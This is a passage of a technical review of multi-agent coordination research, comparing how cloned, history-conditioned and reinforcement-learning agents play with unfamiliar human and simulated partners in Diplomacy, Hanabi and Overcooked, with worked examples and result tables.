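Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents trained to imitate human chess, Go and Diplomacy players tend to play worse than those humans. Training for reward alone does not solve the problem in a game that involves cooperation. An earlier agent, DORA, learned Diplomacy entirely by playing itself and became superhuman in a two-player version. It did poorly in the full game with human-like agents because it had developed expectations that no other players shared.

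Bakhtin and colleagues build on a method called piKL, which looks for a policy π that earns a high reward while staying close to a clone τ. It maximises

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected reward and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities in π are from those in τ. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. Once the calculation has settled, the probability of an action a is proportional to

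τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the estimated value of the action.

The formula can break a run of idle turns. Suppose a clone has just held with every unit and now gives holding again a probability of 0.9 and a sensible attack 0.1. Let the expected final scores be 0.05 for holding and 0.20 for attacking. With λ = 0.03, the difference in value multiplies the odds of attacking by e⁵, or about 148, so the agent attacks 94 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.3, it attacks only 15 per cent of the time. An action that no human would consider has a very low τ(a), so it remains unlikely unless its estimated value is much higher.

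According to Bakhtin and colleagues, earlier work on Diplomacy found that piKL predicted human moves at least as well as plain cloning and played much better. An agent can therefore predict human moves accurately and also play well. piKL's correction would also work on errors that come from past actions, if the value estimates are sound.

Their own agent, Diplodocus, combines this method with self-play. It expects the other players to vary in how closely they follow the clone, and it plays with a low λ. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

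Three experts who reviewed the games disagreed about how well the agents handled alliances. One said the low-λ version seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes wasted its earlier efforts to win an ally. Another said the higher-λ version kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had refused. Both habits would be unsurprising in an agent that is given only the latest orders. Bakhtin and colleagues write that most agents since DipNet have used a similar architecture. But the tournament did not vary the length of the history, so the cause of these habits is uncertain.

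Researchers have used the same idea in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues made their human proxies by cloning the play in a large collection of games, then training the clones for reward with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy. They released only 3,079 games, to encourage others to develop agents that need little data. In their work on human-regularised search, Hu, Wu and colleagues also started from a clone and used search to turn it into a better model of human players. They trained an agent to respond to this model while staying close to human play, and let it search again during real games to handle unusual situations. When teamed with a varied group of people, the agent outscored human experts. Experts who played repeatedly with this agent and with one trained simply as a best response to a clone also did better with this agent.

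How well agents appear to cooperate depends partly on how robust the human proxy is. The off-belief agents, for example, scored much lower with Clone Bot, a plain clone of human players, than with copies of themselves. Part of that gap may come from the agents not knowing human conventions, and part from Clone Bot's mistakes in situations that human pairs seldom reach. Reward training can reduce those mistakes. But the Hanabi experiments changed how the clones were trained, not how much of the past they saw, so they don't show the effect of that history.

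### Rare partners in a large dataset

A larger dataset is also more likely to contain unusual players. If one game in 1,000 involves a certain style of play, a collection of 76 games has a 7 per cent chance of including it, while a collection of 116,275 games should include it about 116 times.

Whether a clone can use those examples depends on how much history it sees. In the game of Left and Right, the clone did badly with a partner who alternated, because nobody in the recordings had alternated. More recordings of the same kinds of pairs would not change that. Suppose instead that one recorded pair in 1,000 alternates together, starting on either side and slipping 10 per cent of the time like everyone else. Suppose also that the clone has learned the frequencies perfectly. After its partner makes five strictly alternating moves, the clone gives only a 7 per cent probability that they are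 an alternating pair. Such pairs are so rare that the partner is still more likely to be someone who keeps to one side and slipped twice. After ten alternating moves, the probability of an alternating pair is 97 per cent.

A clone that sees five past actions would therefore match an alternating partner about 23 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 18 per cent without any such examples. One that sees ten would match it about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the memoryless clone. With enough data, seeing ten actions goes from hurting the clone's play with this partner to helping it, while seeing five still hurts.

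Even with much more data, a real network may not learn a rare pattern. A pattern that occurs in one game in 1,000 hardly affects the average prediction loss, so training does little to make the network represent it. Some partners, such as self-play agents that settle on their own code, also use conventions that no human pair uses. Recordings of people will not contain those conventions, however many games they cover.

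## Does experience with many different partners change the answer?

Recordings of people cover only some conventions, so several researchers have trained agents with partners who follow many different ones. A partner's past actions should help such an agent more, because the best response to the same state during training depended on the partner. The results that most favor using history come from this work, although the agents with history often differ in other ways from the agents they are compared with.

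### A few numbers for each partner

BC3 and BC4 in Niemantsverdriet's experiment received past actions as extra input. Shih and colleagues instead describe each partner by a short list of numbers, φ, which they adjust as they observe the partner. One network turns the partner's identity into φ, which has r entries. A second network turns the current state, including the player's role, into a table G(s) with r rows and one column per action. Multiplying the two gives each action a score:

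score(a | s) = Σₖ φₖ Gₖₐ(s)

The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's score. In training, the two networks learn to predict the recorded actions of both players in each pair. When a new partner arrives, the method starts with a random φ, keeps the second network fixed and adjusts φ to improve the policy's predictions of the partner's moves. The agent then uses the same φ to choose its own moves.

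Suppose one entry of φ represents the direction of traffic in a ring-shaped kitchen. If the partner walks clockwise past the pot, that entry rises, and the policy predicts that both cooks will move clockwise at all the other corners too. The agent can learn this from a few moves because it has only r numbers to estimate. But if a partner differs from the recorded pairs in a way those r numbers don't represent, the agent can only use the nearest fit.

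In the invented game of Left and Right, φ could be a single number. After a long game with a familiar partner who keeps left, the fitted policy plays Left 90 per cent of the time and matches the partner in 82 per cent of rounds. A partner who alternates plays each side equally often, so the fit is halfway between the two conventions and the agent matches in half the rounds, compared with 18 per cent for a clone that sees the partner's last action. Fitting a partner's overall tendencies can therefore preserve the benefit of history and avoid some of the harm. The agent also doesn't treat its own moves as evidence of a convention, because only the partner's moves change φ.

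Shih and colleagues first tested the method with self-play agents. They trained 16 partners for practice and four for testing, using the same algorithm with different random seeds. In a game with 1,000 states, two players scored only if they both chose the same action from several good ones. The method predicted the new partners' choices better than four other adaptive methods. It also made the best predictions in a small version of Hanabi with one colour and four players, after observing 1,000 timesteps of play.

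Better predictions did not always lead to much higher scores. In another task, where two players steered a particle together, the agent scored 297 with new partners before adapting to them and 303 afterwards, while self-play agents scored 313 with themselves. A competing method that only added the partner's identity to the input improved from 274 to 300. In Overcooked, the agent's average score with cloned human partners rose from 21 to 24, with an uncertainty of about 2 in each figure. The competing method's score fell from 23 to 21.

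The user study gives clearer support for the method. Fifty people played Counter Circuit with agents trained by all five methods, playing two 40-second games with each agent. Between the two games, the agents adapted using only the person's actions. In the second game, Shih and colleagues' method scored 26 on average, significantly more than any of the others, although that is little more than one soup per game. Participants had also practised by then, but equally with all five agents, so practice doesn't explain the ranking. Because all five methods adapted to the partner, the study compares ways of using history and has no baseline without it.

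### Copying an agent that already knows the partner

The method of Shih and colleagues learns responses from people, so it can't learn a good response to a partner no recorded person played with. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by training the clone to copy the actions of trained agents instead of people. For each practice partner, it uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning to approximate the best response, the policy that earns the most with that partner.

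The 36 practice partners included 21 with hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes, and 15 from a population trained to behave in varied ways. The clone had a suitable response to copy for every partner, whereas BC3 and BC4 never had one for self-play agents or scripts.

The model, Coordination Transformer or CooT, receives a context C of up to five complete earlier games with the same partner. It also receives the current state s and a few states before it. The target is the action â that the best-response agent would take in s, and the loss is

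L = −log p(â | s, C)

The 36 partners, with 125 contexts each and 70 states per context, gave 315,000 training examples.

An ordinary recurrent clone starts each game with an empty memory and can predict well by continuing what it was doing. CooT keeps information from earlier games. Wang and colleagues write that they draw the state s independently of the games in the context, which would make repeating the last action in the context a poor strategy. However, their pseudocode draws s from the context itself. If they followed it, the model could sometimes find the answer in the context.

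According to Wang and colleagues, each timestep in the context records the state, the agent's own action and the reward, so the partner's moves appear only through the changes they cause in the state. Including the agent's own actions carries the risk that Ortega and colleagues describe. In the training contexts, those actions came from an agent that already knew how to play with the partner. In use, they come from CooT, which at first doesn't know how, and the transformer could treat its own early choices as if they were informed.

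### Unseen partners and successive games

Wang and colleagues trained each agent three times and tested it with at least ten unseen partners per kitchen, playing 50 games with each partner. In Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach the onions and pots, but only one can reach the dishes and the serving counter. HSP (Hidden-Utility Self-Play) is a recurrent agent trained by reinforcement learning with varied partners. The other three agents are clones of the best-response agents. The table gives average scores per game.

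| Kitchen | Memoryless clone | Recurrent clone | HSP | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 28.1 | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 15.2 | 21.4 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 105.5 | 134.0 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 93.6 | 55.0 | 101.9 |
| Average | 50.8 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 68.8 |

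The two ordinary clones closely parallel Niemantsverdriet's experiment, since they learned from the same demonstrations and only one had a memory of the current game. The recurrent clone did better in the three kitchens where the cooks get in each other's way and slightly worse in the two where they mostly work apart. Its average was about two points higher, so history did not hurt play overall with these unfamiliar partners. But these clones learned from more than 8,000 games with 36 partners, compared with six to nine games per kitchen in the thesis. The comparison does not show whether more data, more varied partners or the better teacher prevented the harm.

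CooT's advantage was much larger, particularly when the kitchen offered several recipes. Its scores in successive games indicate roughly how much of that advantage came from the context. In Coordination Ring, it averaged 29.6 in its first game with a partner, when the context was empty, and about 42 over the next four. The memoryless clone averaged 26.2 in the same kitchen, so most of CooT's lead came after it had seen a complete game.

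In Counter Circuit, CooT scored 21.3 in the first game, already about twice the memoryless clone's average, and averaged only 22.7 over the first ten. Much of its lead there must have come from something other than earlier games with the partner, such as the transformer or the few preceding states in its input. It averaged 28.3 over all 50 games, so it probably improved later.

Other tests in Coordination Ring varied the number of earlier games in CooT's context. The score was 33.9 with one game, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that the oldest games become misleading as CooT adapts. The test partners had fixed preferences, so the outdated part would mainly be CooT's own earlier play. That would fit the concern about an agent's own actions as evidence, but the reported averages have no error bars, and differences of a few points may be due to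 chance.

The order of moves within a game also matters. When Wang and colleagues shuffled all the timesteps in the training contexts, the score fell from 37.5 to 29.4. When they shuffled blocks of 20 consecutive timesteps instead, the score was 38.3. So CooT seems to use short sequences of moves, not just totals such as how often the cooks visited each pot.

CooT also adapted when Wang and colleagues replaced its partner with one who had different preferences, taking between one and six games to reach its usual score with the new partner. This is about as fast as one would expect, because after five new games the context no longer contains any games with the old partner.

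### Separating history from variety

CooT and the memoryless clone had the same practice partners and copied the same best-response agents, so the variety of partners and the training target cannot explain the difference between their scores. But the clone did not use a transformer, so the difference could still come from the type of network as well as from the context.

Reducing the number of practice partners lowered both scores in Coordination Ring:

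| Training data | Memoryless clone | CooT |
|---|---|---|
| 36 partners, up to 250 games each | 26.2 | 38.3 |
| 24 partners | 21.5 | 33.7 |
| 12 partners | 15.3 | 29.1 |
| 36 partners, 150 games each | 17.8 | 27.4 |

CooT kept a lead of 12 to 14 points as the number of partners fell. With 12 partners, it still scored higher than the memoryless clone with 36. This suggests that the context can help even when the agent has practised with relatively few partners.

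Both agents did better with more partners, but more partners also meant more data. Twelve partners with up to 250 games each gave at most 3,000 games, while 36 partners with 150 games each gave 5,400. CooT scored about the same with either dataset, so this experiment doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from the variety of partners. Measuring that would require changing the number of partners while keeping the total number of games constant.

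The effect of the training target is harder to isolate, because all the clones in these tests copied best-response agents. Copying good responses was not enough by itself, since the memoryless clone copied the same ones and scored 18 points less than CooT on average. It had to learn a single compromise between 36 best-response agents that sometimes acted differently in the same state. One could test the target's effect by training CooT's network on the same partners but having it copy less well-adapted teammates.

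Other ways of using history from earlier games did worse than using none. When Wang and colleagues added a summary of recent games to HSP's input, its average score fell from 56.2 to 40.2. A second version, based on a method called PACE, also learned to identify the agent's practice partner, and scored 36.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the summaries lost important details and became misleading with new partners. They found settings that improved the first version in Coordination Ring, but these did not help in most other kitchens.

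PLASTIC, which uses Bayesian inference to choose from a fixed library of responses, scored 19.4 in Coordination Ring, less than the memoryless clone. We would expect this if the library lacked the new partner's type and the agent chose a response intended for another type. Both PLASTIC and the agents with summaries had experience with varied partners, so such experience does not make every use of a partner's history safe.

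Wang and colleagues drew their test partners from the same collection of policies as the practice partners and selected them for variety. The best-response agents for practice partners scored low with test partners, so the test required more than a memorised response. They also compared the partners' action probabilities in 10,000 sampled states. On a standard measure, the practice partners differed from the test partners by 0.331 on average, while a random policy differed from them by only 0.298. This comparison may make the gap between practice and test partners look larger than it is, because a random policy gives every action some probability and so never differs completely from any partner. Both groups also came from the same training methods and had similar kinds of preferences.

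Wang and colleagues also tested unseen human partners, with 36 participants each playing eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. CooT averaged 63.5, a population-trained agent called MEP 53.0, the memoryless clone 51.0 and HSP 40.5. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. They rated its ability to adapt at 3.1, only slightly above MEP's 2.9. Nine mentioned adaptation in their comments on CooT, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. The memoryless clone scored nearly twice as high with people as with the simulated partners. People can make up for an agent's weaknesses, so a high score with them doesn't always mean that the agent adapted.

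### Swapping partners between recordings

Collecting games with many different people is expensive, and one alternative is to recombine existing recordings. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Out*, do this in a game where two players move objects of different weights and shapes through narrow passages. They look for two recordings in which the agent's player starts and ends a short stretch of play in matching poses, then swap the partners' states between the two stretches. This gives the agent an example of the same behaviour alongside a partner who did something else.

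This method teaches the agent to act consistently when differences in the partner's behaviour don't matter. It also joins pieces of play by different partners, so the partner in a new recording may suddenly change habits. A history-conditioned clone trained on such data would learn to rely less on its partner's earlier actions. That could help with a partner whose moves it would otherwise misinterpret, but the clone might also ignore partner habits that last all game.

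The exchange doesn't remove every misleading association. Suppose the players who went left around a counter always had a partner who had just stepped north. The method exchanges partners only between players whose start and end poses match, so every player who went left still has a partner who stepped north. The exchange can also remove a real association. If a player waited because the partner blocked a doorway, an exchange may pair the wait with a partner who was far from the doorway.

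Kang and colleagues collected more than 1,000 games from 36 people. To test the agents on unseen behaviour, they split the participants into two groups, trained an agent on each group's games and had the two agents play together. These partners are new individuals from the same pool, much like the human proxy in Overcooked. The full method outperformed earlier ones with both AI and human partners, but it also simulates the results of possible actions before choosing one, so its overall advantage cannot be credited to the exchanged partners alone.

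### Agents that learn from reward

The remaining systems use reinforcement learning. They show how an agent can use history after practising with its partners and seeing the results, which an ordinary clone never does.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, avoid the cost of training a separate population of partners. Training one agent with such a population could take more than 15 hours, compared with less than one for self-play. In their method, E3T, the practice partner is a copy of the agent's own policy that sometimes acts at random:

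π_partner = ε π_random + (1 − ε) π_agent

A larger ε makes the partner's moves more varied but less competent. In the game of Left and Right, an agent that had settled on Left would practise with a partner who also keeps left but makes more mistakes. The agent would learn to tolerate unexpected moves, but wouldn't necessarily encounter a partner with another convention.

In E3T, one network summarizes the partner's last k actions and the states in which they occurred, and a second network uses this summary and the current state to predict the partner's next action. The agent's policy receives the predicted probabilities as well as the state. Because the prediction network has its own training target, the designer can check whether it predicts a new partner's actions well, which is harder when the history goes straight into the policy.

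Yan and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of wrong predictions. If the predicted probabilities differ from the partner's true ones by at most ε_m in every state, an agent that responds optimally to the predictions loses at most

2γε_m α / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best response to the real partner. Here α is the largest reward per timestep and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and no negative rewards, the total discounted reward is at most 100α, and the bound exceeds this once ε_m is above about half a per cent. It therefore gives a useful guarantee only when predictions are almost perfect, which is unlikely with an unfamiliar partner.

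The test partners for E3T included agents trained by several other methods, such as ordinary self-play and MEP, which is a harder test than using new random seeds of the same method. Averaged over five kitchens, E3T did as well as or better than the population-trained agents with much less training. These results reflect both the random moves in training and the predictions, so they do not show how much the history alone helps.

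GAMMA, the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trains an agent with partners generated by a model that can learn from simulated players or human recordings. Wang and colleagues trained a version on games from 32 simulated agents and tested it with the same unseen partners as CooT. It scored 29.8 in Coordination Ring, almost the same as CooT's first-game score, and 9.6 in Counter Circuit, where CooT scored 21.3.

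CooT had no earlier games to draw on in this comparison, so its higher score in Counter Circuit is not evidence that remembering earlier games helps. In Coordination Ring, practice with generated partners was about as useful as CooT's training until CooT had seen its partner play. The comparison may understate how well GAMMA can play with people, since the test used neither human recordings nor partners who adapt.

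### Skills for different partners

An agent benefits from recognising a partner only if it can play in several ways. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) divide their agent into a manager and a controller. The manager has a recurrent memory and chooses a skill from a set of five or six, depending on the kitchen. The controller chooses actions based on the current state and skill until the agent switches skills.

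When such agents learn only from soups delivered, all their skills may become the same. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a reward for making skills different:

r = D(π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s))

Here z is the current skill, π(· | s) is the average policy over all skills, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose each, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If every skill leads to the same action probabilities, the reward is zero. If two equally likely skills always turn in opposite directions at a junction, the reward is about 0.69. The partner's actions do not appear in this formula, so the reward encourages different responses but does not ensure that they suit different partners. The manager has to learn how to match skills to partners from the shared score.

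The agent practised with 16 self-play partners of different styles and skill levels. Ahmad and colleagues tested it with new partners made in the same way, and also with a cloned human proxy and 24 people. The table compares their agent with HiPT, an earlier method that also uses a manager and skills.

| Kitchen | New simulated partners: HiPT | New simulated partners: new method | People: HiPT | People: new method |
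|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 117.9 | 173.0 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 86.2 | 140.6 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 96.0 | 115.4 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38.1 | 60.4 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 35.6 | 44.3 | 20 | 35 |

Ahmad and colleagues report an improvement of 22 to 47 per cent with people, but their average scores imply gains of about 30 to 75 per cent. They don't report how much the human scores varied. The new agent also did better than HiPT when paired with the human proxy in every kitchen.

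Both methods trained with the same partners and used a recurrent network, so neither partner variety nor access to history explains the difference. It more likely comes from the reward for distinct skills and the new rule for ending a skill. DIAYN, another agent with skills, trained with the same partners but scored only 1.5 in Asymmetric Advantages and 1.2 in Counter Circuit. Ahmad and colleagues did not test their agent without its recurrent memory, so their results don't show how much the partner's past behaviour contributed.

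### Partners who are adapting too

Most of these practice partners keep the same policy throughout a game, but a person may be trying to work out what the agent will do. If each waits for the other to commit, neither learns anything. To address this, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, first train simulated humans to adapt to a set of fixed robot policies. They then freeze the simulated humans and train the final robot with them. The robot's policy receives the current observation and a learned summary of the history.

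In a version of Overcooked that requires cooperation, the simulated humans learned to wait until their partner's actions revealed its plan. The final robot learned to commit to a plan first. Agents trained by other methods kept switching between recipes when they met partners who adapted.

In the game of Left and Right, committing to one move can help. If a partner copies the agent's last move, an agent that always plays Left will match it in every round after the first. The agent needs past actions only to discover that its partner is adapting, and after that it does best by repeating the same move.

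Biswas and colleagues tested their robot with eight unseen adaptive partners. With 25 games per round, it succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time with every partner. In a shorter test, with ten rounds of five games, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next-best method and 55 per cent for PACE. LIAM, which also learns a representation of its partner, never succeeded. An agent can therefore fail even with a summary of its partner's past if it has not learned how that partner will respond to it.

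Biswas and colleagues call the test partners "seeds", which suggests that they differ from the practice partners mainly in their random starting weights. A real person might wait longer than these simulated humans or commit at the same moment as the robot. Biswas and colleagues have not yet tested the robot with people but plan to run user studies next.

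## Is the partner unfamiliar, or the situations the partner creates?

A new partner can lower an agent's score in two ways. The partner may create a situation unlike any in the recordings, for example by leaving plates on every counter. Or the kitchen may look ordinary, but the partner may have paused or doubled back where a person would have walked straight on. Only a history-conditioned policy receives those odd moves as input, and they may lead it to choose the wrong action.

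Let s be the state and h the partner's recent actions. If P is their distribution in the recordings and Q their distribution in games with the new partner, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two splits into two parts:

D(Q(s, h) ‖ P(s, h)) = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) + E[D(Q(h | s) ‖ P(h | s))]

where E is the average over the states that occur with the new partner. The first part measures how unfamiliar the states are, which matters to every clone. The second measures how unfamiliar the partner's recent actions are in a given state, and only a policy with those actions in its input can react to them.

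Familiar inputs don't guarantee a good response. In the game of Left and Right, the state never changes, and an alternating partner's last action is Left half the time, just as in the recordings. Both parts of the divergence are therefore zero for a clone that is given one past action. The clone still matches this partner in only 18 per cent of rounds, because it predicts that the partner will repeat each action.

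A memoryless policy can also score poorly when a partner behaves oddly in a familiar state. For example, it may collide with a partner who turns left where most people turn right. A low score alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent misread its partner. Comparing an agent that receives the partner's actions as input with one that doesn't, when both play with the same partner, gives better evidence.

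### Unfamiliar states in the original kitchens

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents in the original Overcooked kitchens fail with new partners mostly because they reach states they never trained on. The paper illustrates this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game used to explain off-belief learning. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light either of two bulbs. Even-numbered bulbs always mean a cat and odd-numbered bulbs always mean a dog, so Bob can guess the pet correctly whichever button Alice prefers.

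The players don't need to agree on a code, but separately trained pairs failed when they swapped partners. Each Bob had learned to interpret only the bulbs that his own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every other Alice.

Gessler and colleagues then trained ten self-play agents for each of the five kitchens and tested every pairing over 500 games. They repeated this with a second group of agents whose training games started from a wider range of states. They collected these states by letting the agents in the group play with each other and saving every tenth state, and they started later training games from randomly chosen saved states. They refreshed the collection ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, for the same total number of timesteps as in the first group.

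| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with a copy | Ordinary training: with other agents | Wider starting states: with a copy | Wider starting states: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

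The wider range of starting states more than doubled the average score with other agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. In Forced Coordination, it nearly eliminated the difference between an agent playing with a copy of itself and playing with another agent. Gessler and colleagues conclude that these kitchens mainly test whether an agent can handle many states and are unsuitable for measuring coordination with new partners.

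The evidence for this conclusion is strong but incomplete. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, where partners most often get in each other's way. The saved states also came from games between the agents that later served as test partners, so training covered the situations those partners tended to create. No two agents trained together, but they all started from the same collection of states, which could have nudged them towards the same traffic direction.

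*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains one self-play agent in a huge range of computer-generated kitchens and reports better play with new partners than training with varied partners. Wider state coverage may not be the only reason, since variety in kitchens may also discourage habits that work in only one of them. Combining varied kitchens with varied partners is harder. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier attempt with standard models did not perform well.

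### What this means for the Delft result

In the original kitchens, Gessler and colleagues tested agents that had no memory and had not learned from people, and these agents still failed with new partners. Niemantsverdriet's clones could therefore have lost many of their points with the self-play agent without misreading anything. Other low scores with new partners in these kitchens could have the same explanation. High scores are ambiguous too, since an agent may cope with many states without learning anything about its partner.

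BC3 and BC4 scored lower than the baseline with the same partners. Unfamiliar states alone don't easily explain this, because the baseline also had to handle the states those partners created. But an agent's own actions also affect which states it reaches. If BC4 repeated its last move and blocked a doorway, it could reach states that the baseline avoided. The thesis recorded scores but not how often each agent encountered unfamiliar states, so we can't tell whether such states explain the lower scores.

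Gessler and colleagues' main test also used new partners trained by the same method as the agent. They acknowledge that partners with other strategies and skill levels are a harder problem, and that the original kitchens have been a useful challenge for studying it. Their result therefore applies more directly to Niemantsverdriet's self-play partner than to his scripted one.

### Kitchens that require communication

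To make coordination matter more, Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which cooks can't see everything. In their experiments, each cook sees only two cells in every direction, and starting positions are random. The required recipe changes after a delivery and appears on a sign that only one cook can see. The pair loses 20 points for delivering the wrong soup.

The kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a larger version. In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, the cook who sees the sign can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook. The "test-time protocol" kitchens have no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can develop a code as they play. In the "demo cook" kitchens, a cook can reveal the recipe only through its actions, such as putting the right ingredient into a pot.

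Agents trained by ordinary self-play did well with copies of themselves, averaging about 145 to 195 points. The next table gives their average scores with separately trained partners, and the scores for three other methods. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier versions of those agents.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Wider starting states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
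|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

A wider range of starting states helped a good deal in the simple demo-cook kitchen, where an ingredient in the pot indicates the recipe without any private signal. Elsewhere, most of the gap remained. Self-play agents had learned private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and a new partner responded by stalling or repeatedly delivering the wrong soup.

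The experiment shows that memory is not enough when training has taught the agent only one code. It doesn't show how much the agents gained from remembering their partner's actions, because all the agents in these kitchens had a recurrent memory, which they needed partly to remember a recipe after the sign was out of sight.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two ways of training transformers to use a record of past play in the same version of the game. One trained them to continue recordings of other agents improving over time. The other trained them to predict an expert's action from past play, much as CooT does. The practice partners had learned by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules. Each partner kept a fixed policy throughout.

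Both methods often scored below agents that acted at random, and their scores did not improve noticeably as they saw more of a partner's play. Jing and colleagues varied the length of the record and the use of the partner's actions, and concluded that the settings alone did not explain the failure. The penalty for wrong soups may account for part of the low scores, because an agent acting at random seldom completes a soup and so rarely incurs the penalty. The results still suggest that CooT's success with past games may not carry over to kitchens with hidden information and less familiar partners.

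### Separate tests for states and partners

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrow the idea of unit tests from software engineering. They put an agent in a specific situation where the right response is clear and check whether it succeeds within a time limit, rather than averaging the score over whole games. They run each test 50 times, varying details such as the cooks' positions.

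In the state tests, the right action is the same whoever the partner is. For example, if a finished soup is sitting on a counter, the agent should deliver it. In the partner tests, the right action depends on the other cook, who may insist on carrying a soup through the spot where the agent is standing. Some of the partner tests require memory, because the agent should notice when the partner has stopped playing or is acting at random, and take over its tasks.

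Knott and colleagues tested clones of human players and a hand-written planner whose settings they had fitted to human games. They used four new kitchens and also measured the average score with a varied group of 20 simulated partners.

| Agent | State tests passed | Partner tests passed | Memory tests passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Fitted planner | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

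The average scores differ by only six points, but the planner passed almost four times as many state tests. The clones did worst on the tests where the partner's identity hardly matters. They had no memory, so misreading a partner's past actions can't explain these failures.

An agent can pass the memory tests without remembering its partner. A version of the planner set to play as well as possible passed 75 per cent of them this way, more than agents trained by reinforcement learning with recurrent networks. A competent player will often do an absent partner's work because the soup needs delivering, whether or not it has noticed the absence. A pass can therefore count as evidence of memory only if the test is also run on a memoryless agent for comparison. These tests would be worth running on clones like BC4, because in human recordings a partner who has stood still for five timesteps is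 often about to move again.

Knott and colleagues also tried starting training games from states in human recordings. This helped their agents pass more tests, but average scores with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. In the later experiment by Gessler and colleagues, a wider range of starting states substantially raised scores with new partners. One likely reason for the difference is that those states came from games among the test partners themselves. Knott and colleagues had warned that human games might contain the wrong states for games between a person and an agent.

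### Measuring how much partners differ

Testing with a single unfamiliar partner shows little about how performance changes as partners become less familiar. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generates a range of test partners by giving each one, in addition to the normal reward, a different bonus or penalty for events such as picking up a dish. It also trains an approximate best response to each partner.

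They choose test partners whose best responses differ, because two partners may behave differently but require the same help. For each best response, they count events during play and store the counts in a vector θ. The similarity of two best responses i and j is the dot product θᵢ · θⱼ, and the diversity of the set is the determinant of the matrix of similarities. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is zero if the best responses produce the same mix of events and one if they have no events in common.

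The toolkit also adjusts for the partner's ability:

relative score = J(π, σ) / J(BR(σ), σ)

where BR(σ) is the best response to partner σ. An agent that earns 40 points with a partner who allows at most 50 gets 0.8, while 40 points out of a possible 200 gets 0.2.

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods using three kinds of test partner and compared each ranking with the one from games with people. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. In Counter Circuit, their own partners gave a correlation of 1.00, cloned human proxies 0.60 and self-play partners 0.10. In Coordination Ring, the figures were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70. The results are encouraging and suggest that a study using only self-play partners may rank agents quite differently than games with people would, but five methods and two kitchens are too few to be conclusive.

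Selecting partners for diversity may matter less when the pool is already varied. When Wang, Chuang and colleagues replaced CooT's selected test partners with two random samples from the pool, the relative performance of the leading methods stayed stable.

The source of the partners can matter more. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates practice partners by simulating limits on human perception and movement. In preliminary tests, agents trained with these partners performed no worse when the method of generating test partners changed, while agents from two population-based methods did worse. A planned study will test whether the advantage extends to human partners.

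*JaxAHT* (2026) provides a newer set of scripts, trained agents and partners derived from human play for Overcooked and two other games. It also uses relative scores, but finds that training a best response from scratch often underestimates the best score achievable with a partner, which makes the denominator too small and the agent look better than it is. In its comparison of training methods, inferring a representation of the partner from past play helped mainly in tasks where partners had distinct roles.

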